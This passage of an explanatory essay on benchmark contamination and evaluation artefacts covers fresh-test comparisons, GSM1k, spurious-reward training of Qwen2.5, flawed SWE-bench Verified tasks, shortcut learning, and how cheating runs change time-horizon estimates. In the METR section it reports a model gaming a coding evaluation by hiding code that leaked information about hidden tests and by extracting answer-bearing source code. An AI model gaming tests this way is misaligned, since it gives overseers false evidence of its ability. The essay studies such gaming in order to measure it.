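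Bazzani and Mossing did not find that quotation was a major problem for their audits so far, but they found that longer training could make descriptions less useful. Two of their tests measured whether the descriptions revealed when a book was written and whether they gave a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem. Performance on both improved early in training and then declined, while the reconstruction reward continued to rise.

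## Telling a capability from an exploited artefact

A test score can stop reflecting the ability it is supposed to measure, much as the reward in Bazzani and Mossing's experiments stopped reflecting how useful the descriptions were. Finding a channel doesn't show how well the score reflects ability, because a model may have trained on a question it could have answered anyway. A model with no hidden channel may still owe its score to an artefact, such as wrong options that are easy to spot.

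### The comparison an auditor needs

To find out how much of a score came from a channel, an auditor needs to know what the model would have scored with the channel closed and the difficulty unchanged. For contamination, measuring this directly requires retraining the model on clean data. Auditors usually give the model a fresh test instead, with new questions of the same kind that it can't have trained on.

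A model may score lower on a fresh test because the new questions are harder, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model exploited an artefact in the old test. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. They concluded that accuracy fell because the new pictures were slightly harder, not because researchers had tuned their models to the old ones.

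The auditor therefore also tests models that had no access to the public test. Here is an invented example:

| | Public test | Fresh test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| Unexposed models | 70% | 66% | 4 points |

The unexposed models can't have memorised either test, so their 4-point drop measures how much harder the fresh test is. The auditor subtracts this from the suspect model's 12-point drop and attributes the remaining 8 points to exposure. Economists call this method difference in differences.

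The subtraction is valid only if the fresh test's extra difficulty lowers the suspect model's score and the unexposed models' scores equally. If the new questions are longer and the suspect model handles long questions badly, part of the 8 points would come from that weakness rather than from exposure to the original test. The unexposed models should therefore resemble the suspect in ability and design, but they are often older and weaker, because only older models have training data that certainly predates the test.

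Random variation also affects the 8-point figure. If each test has 1,000 questions and the four scores vary independently, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so the true figure could easily be as low as 3 or as high as 13. With 250 questions per test, the standard error doubles and the result is barely distinguishable from zero.

### Near the ceiling

A model that scores 70% has 30 points left to gain, while one that scores 96% has only 4, so equal differences in percentage points don't represent equal differences in difficulty. An alternative is to assume the harder test divides every model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor. The unexposed models' odds fall from 70/30 on the public test to 66/34 on the fresh one, a factor of 1.20. Multiplying the suspect model's odds on the fresh test, 78/22, by this factor implies that it would have scored 81% on the public test without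 exposure. Under this assumption, exposure added 9 points instead of 8.

The choice of method matters more when scores are near 100%. Suppose a stronger suspect model falls from 100% to 96%. Subtracting the unexposed models' 4-point drop leaves zero, which suggests that exposure didn't raise the model's score. By the odds method, the model would have scored 96.6% on the public test without exposure, so exposure added 3.4 points.

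Even when a fresh test is exactly as hard as the original, the drop in a model's score measures how much memorisation raised its original score, not how much of the test it memorised. Suppose two models have memorised a whole test. Without memorisation, one would have scored 50% and the other 97%. Both score 100% on the original, but on the fresh test their scores fall by 50 and 3 points. A small drop in a strong model's score is therefore good evidence that it can solve this kind of question, but weak evidence that its training data excluded the test.

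### A fresh copy of a school mathematics test

Zhang, Da and colleagues made this comparison for GSM8K, a public test from 2021, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write a matching test, GSM1k, without help from a language model. The writers produced 2,108 problems, of which 1,375 remained after other people had solved and checked them. The team then selected 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

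They checked the difficulty in three ways:

- People who had to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new test may be slightly easier.
- Two language models trained only on data from before 2021 scored about the same on both.

The last check is the most similar to the example's use of unexposed models. But both models are poor at mathematics, and a model that solves almost nothing on either test can't show whether one test is harder than the other.

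The worst models scored 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on the public test. Nearly all versions of Phi and Mistral did better on the public test, whereas the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no gap. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, so its ability was real, though memorisation had inflated its public score.

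To see whether contamination explained the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was 0.36, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Some models did not fit the pattern. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data and assigned the test a high probability, but had almost no gap. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps even though it assigned the text a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its reward model, which scored solution steps during training, leaked information about the correct reasoning. Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on it, for example by keeping whichever saved version scores best.

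The leading models may have small gaps because their developers filtered the data more carefully, or because the models could solve the problems without relying on memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. A ceiling effect also limits the test, since the best models already scored over 95% on GSM8K.

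GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest, because its creators promised to publish it by June 2025 and a public test can enter training data. Later tests take new questions from competitions held after a model's training data ends, or generate them with programs. Generated questions are easy to produce and certainly new, but Zhang and colleagues point out that changing the numbers in old questions covers only a small part of what a person could ask.

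### Random rewards that seemed to teach mathematics

Fresh tests became central to a dispute in 2025 over Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
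3. Each reward r becomes an advantage, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clip limits how far the probability of a token can move in one round.

They then replaced the correct reward with worse ones. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

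| An answer earned the reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| It was correct | 29.1 |
| It matched the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A virtual coin landed heads | 21.4 |
| It contained a result in the required format | 13.8 |

The coin toss, a null input for training, produced 21.4 of the 29.1 points, so only 7.7 points on this test depended on the reward being correct. A developer who tried a new reward on this model alone could easily have mistaken a gain of 20 points for evidence that the reward worked. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse when trained with the coin toss.

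On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones added 15.3. On the 2025 edition, which postdates the models' training data, the weak and random rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This is what we would expect from contamination, but each edition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

### The case for memory

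Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question and checked whether it wrote the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 |

The model also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. With only 40% of the text, it still answered 41.2% correctly. A model can't work out an answer from a question that lacks essential information, so this is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems and their solutions were in the training data.

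To test whether memory produced the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated RandomCalculation, a set of new arithmetic problems with one to 20 steps, and repeated the training on those with five and ten steps. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, beyond the model's best result in 16 attempts before the training. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these largely disappeared on the ten-step ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, explains the success on MATH-500.

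This experiment closes the channel but also changes the task. RandomCalculation consists of long sums with fractions and powers, while MATH-500 covers subjects such as geometry and number theory. A way of reasoning that helps in geometry may be useless for a long sum. A stronger test would use new problems that match MATH-500 in style and difficulty, as GSM1k did for GSM8K.

Wu and colleagues also found that the model's answers changed less during training on MATH-500 than on RandomCalculation, which they take as a sign of memorisation. With random rewards, the overlap score between old and new answers was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on RandomCalculation. But the gap was about as large with correct rewards (0.56 against about 0.2), so most of it may come from the kind of problem.

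### The case for existing skill

Shao and colleagues proposed that training brought out a skill the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the result. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. (One of their tables gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

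Telling the model to start its answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. Its weights had not changed, so it must already have been able to solve those problems in some way. The same instruction lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

The increase in code use can't account for the whole gain. If answers with and without code had kept their original accuracy, the rise from 65% to 95.6% would have added about 10 of the 21.4 points. Shao and colleagues mention avoiding repetition as another habit that training can strengthen.

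Some of the gain may reflect a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model scored much higher without the official chat template, the fixed wording placed around each question. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the model back to that level. Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise the initial score substantially. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in this and other papers with official or standardised ones, and argued that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with good prompting.

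Random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can rise in one round of training. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the maximum would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never affects it. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping blocks some of the upward pushes for uncertain tokens and none for those the model already prefers. On balance, training strengthens whatever the model was already likely to write.

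This mechanism would strengthen either a memorised answer or a habit of writing code, so it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also dispute its importance in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive a bound on the clip's effect and argue that the effect is too small to act as a learning signal, although clipping does make the model's output less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen-Math can't explain.

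Two further studies make it less likely that memory or code alone is a general explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped Llama on two kinds of reasoning task, although the model almost never wrote code before or after training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless sequences of tokens. The results depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the sequence. The training text contained no problems to learn from in either case, so the instruction must have brought out something the model already had, which could still include memorised answers.

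*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, leaves the question open because the studies use different prompts, clipping and models. Both explanations can also be true. One way to separate them would be to split MATH-500 into the 273 questions whose text the model can complete from the first 60% and the 227 whose text it can't. If random rewards raise the score only on the first group, memory is the likely cause. A similar rise in both groups would favour existing skill, provided the groups are equally difficult and the model had similar room to improve on each.

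Either way, the random reward taught the model no mathematics. Shao and colleagues write in their revised abstract of February 2026 that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", and in the conference version they recommend random rewards as a routine control. A developer may still value a training method that brings out existing skill, since users benefit only from the skills a model uses. The gains are misleading only if someone credits the reward with teaching the skill.

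### Known answers and flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

The Qwen dispute concerns effects that raise a score, but SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, shows that an artefact can also lower one. Its 500 tasks come from public Python projects. For each task, a model receives a bug description and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the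 description. The remaining seven had other problems.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed. But the 82 flawed tasks are still 16.4% of all 500. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, only slightly above the best published score at the time, 80.9%.

The audit also found that models had already been exposed to some of the tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest examples for this. OpenAI doesn't report what share of tasks the models had memorised.

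When a test requires a name that the task description doesn't state, a model that has memorised the original fix can supply it, while an equally good programmer who hasn't seen the fix would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included the fact that version 4.1 of Django, a web framework, had introduced a parameter called `edit_only`. The tests required this parameter, but the description didn't clearly specify it.

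A hypothetical example shows how this hides differences in ability. Suppose the other 418 tasks are sound and two models each pass 401 tasks in total, or 80.2%. The first passes 401 sound tasks and none of the flawed ones, so it solves 95.9% of the sound tasks. The second passes 370 sound tasks and 31 flawed ones from memory, so it solves only 88.5% of the sound tasks.

OpenAI concludes that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. The audit supports the claim that exposure helps on badly specified tasks, but without a new test it doesn't measure how much of the overall progress came from exposure. An auditor could add the missing requirements to the flawed tasks and compare each model's score before and after. An unexposed model should improve more than one that had already learned the requirements through exposure.

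Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI had recommended replacing it with SWE-Bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI has since audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and reports that the best scores on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months.

### Three estimates for one model

A model can also open a channel during the test itself. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

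METR summarises ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depends on how METR counts the runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave them out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
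| Count them as successes | Over 270 | Not stated |

Each way of scoring the runs in which the model cheated makes a different assumption about what it would have done with the loophole closed. Counting these runs as failures, METR's usual rule, assumes that the model would never have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes assumes that it always would have. Leaving them out assumes that the tasks on which it cheated are like the rest. Excluding them also removed all the data for several long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

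Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks, of which eight succeed honestly, six fail and six involve cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those runs are excluded, and 70% if they count as successes. Only the first rate is below 50%, so whether the model's 50% time horizon is shorter or longer than these tasks depends on how cheating is counted.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate is close to that of Claude Opus 4.6. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR judged that GPT-5.6's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals.

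The direct remedy is to close the loopholes and run the same tasks again, which keeps the difficulty unchanged and requires no new test. Rewording the instructions may also help, since METR believes the wording affects how often a model cheats. But telling the model not to exploit a loophole doesn't close it, so the auditor still has to check the runs for cheating.

Finding a loophole takes skill, and a security team might want to measure that skill. METR's tasks were meant to measure software development, so a successful exploit in them is an artefact, but the same exploit could be a correct solution in a test of hacking ability.

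### When a predictive feature counts as an artefact

Researchers disagree about whether a model's use of an unexpected regularity is a fault. In a 2020 article on shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. One of their examples is a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had taken them. This worked because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, but the system did worse on X-rays from new hospitals. On this view, an auditor should test a model under conditions where the shortcut no longer works.

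Ilyas and colleagues had argued in 2019 that some features that look like errors to people really do predict the answer. For a two-class problem with labels y = ±1, they call a feature f useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

so that it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an adversary makes the worst small change δ to the input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

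A useful feature is non-robust if small adversarial changes to the input can stop it from predicting the correct label. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" argues that image classifiers rely on many such features, and that adversarial examples work by changing them.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) tests whether the invisible patterns that fool an image classifier also help predict the true class of ordinary pictures. Each training picture was altered very slightly so that an existing classifier assigned it to the next class in the list, and was then labelled with that class. A picture of a dog, for example, still looked like a dog but had the pattern and the label of a frog. A new classifier trained only on these pictures was right on about 44% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, where guessing gives 10%. Relying on the visible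 shapes would have led it to call dogs frogs, so the invisible patterns must predict the true class in ordinary pictures too.

The experiment shows that a feature can be invisible and fragile without being an accident of the test, but not that such a feature is acceptable for every purpose. Geirhos and colleagues could agree that the patterns predict the class and still call them shortcuts, because a classifier that relies on them fails when a small change removes them. The disagreement is largely about which conditions the model should handle.

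A memorised answer is an artefact on both views, because it is useful for one question and predicts nothing about new ones. Similarly, CycleGAN's hidden code predicts the dots on the roof very well within the training loop, but only because the generator that made the map put it there. Real maps don't contain the code, so the feature is absent in ordinary use.

Qwen's code reasoning is harder to classify. According to Shao and colleagues, the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, so it had learned more than a list of answers. When they retold the questions as a different story, it stopped using code. Using code is part of the ability if the claim is that the model can solve standard exam questions with new numbers, but it looks more like a shortcut if the claim is that the model can reason about mathematics in any wording. Semantic duplicates of MuSR puzzles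 are hard to classify for the same reason, since training on them helped with other puzzles of that type but did not clearly help beyond it.

An auditor can make such cases easier to judge by writing down, before the test, where the ability is supposed to apply, and then checking whether the feature is present there and still predicts the answer. GPT-5.2's knowledge of `edit_only` would help a company that builds websites with Django, but not one whose private software has never appeared in any training data.
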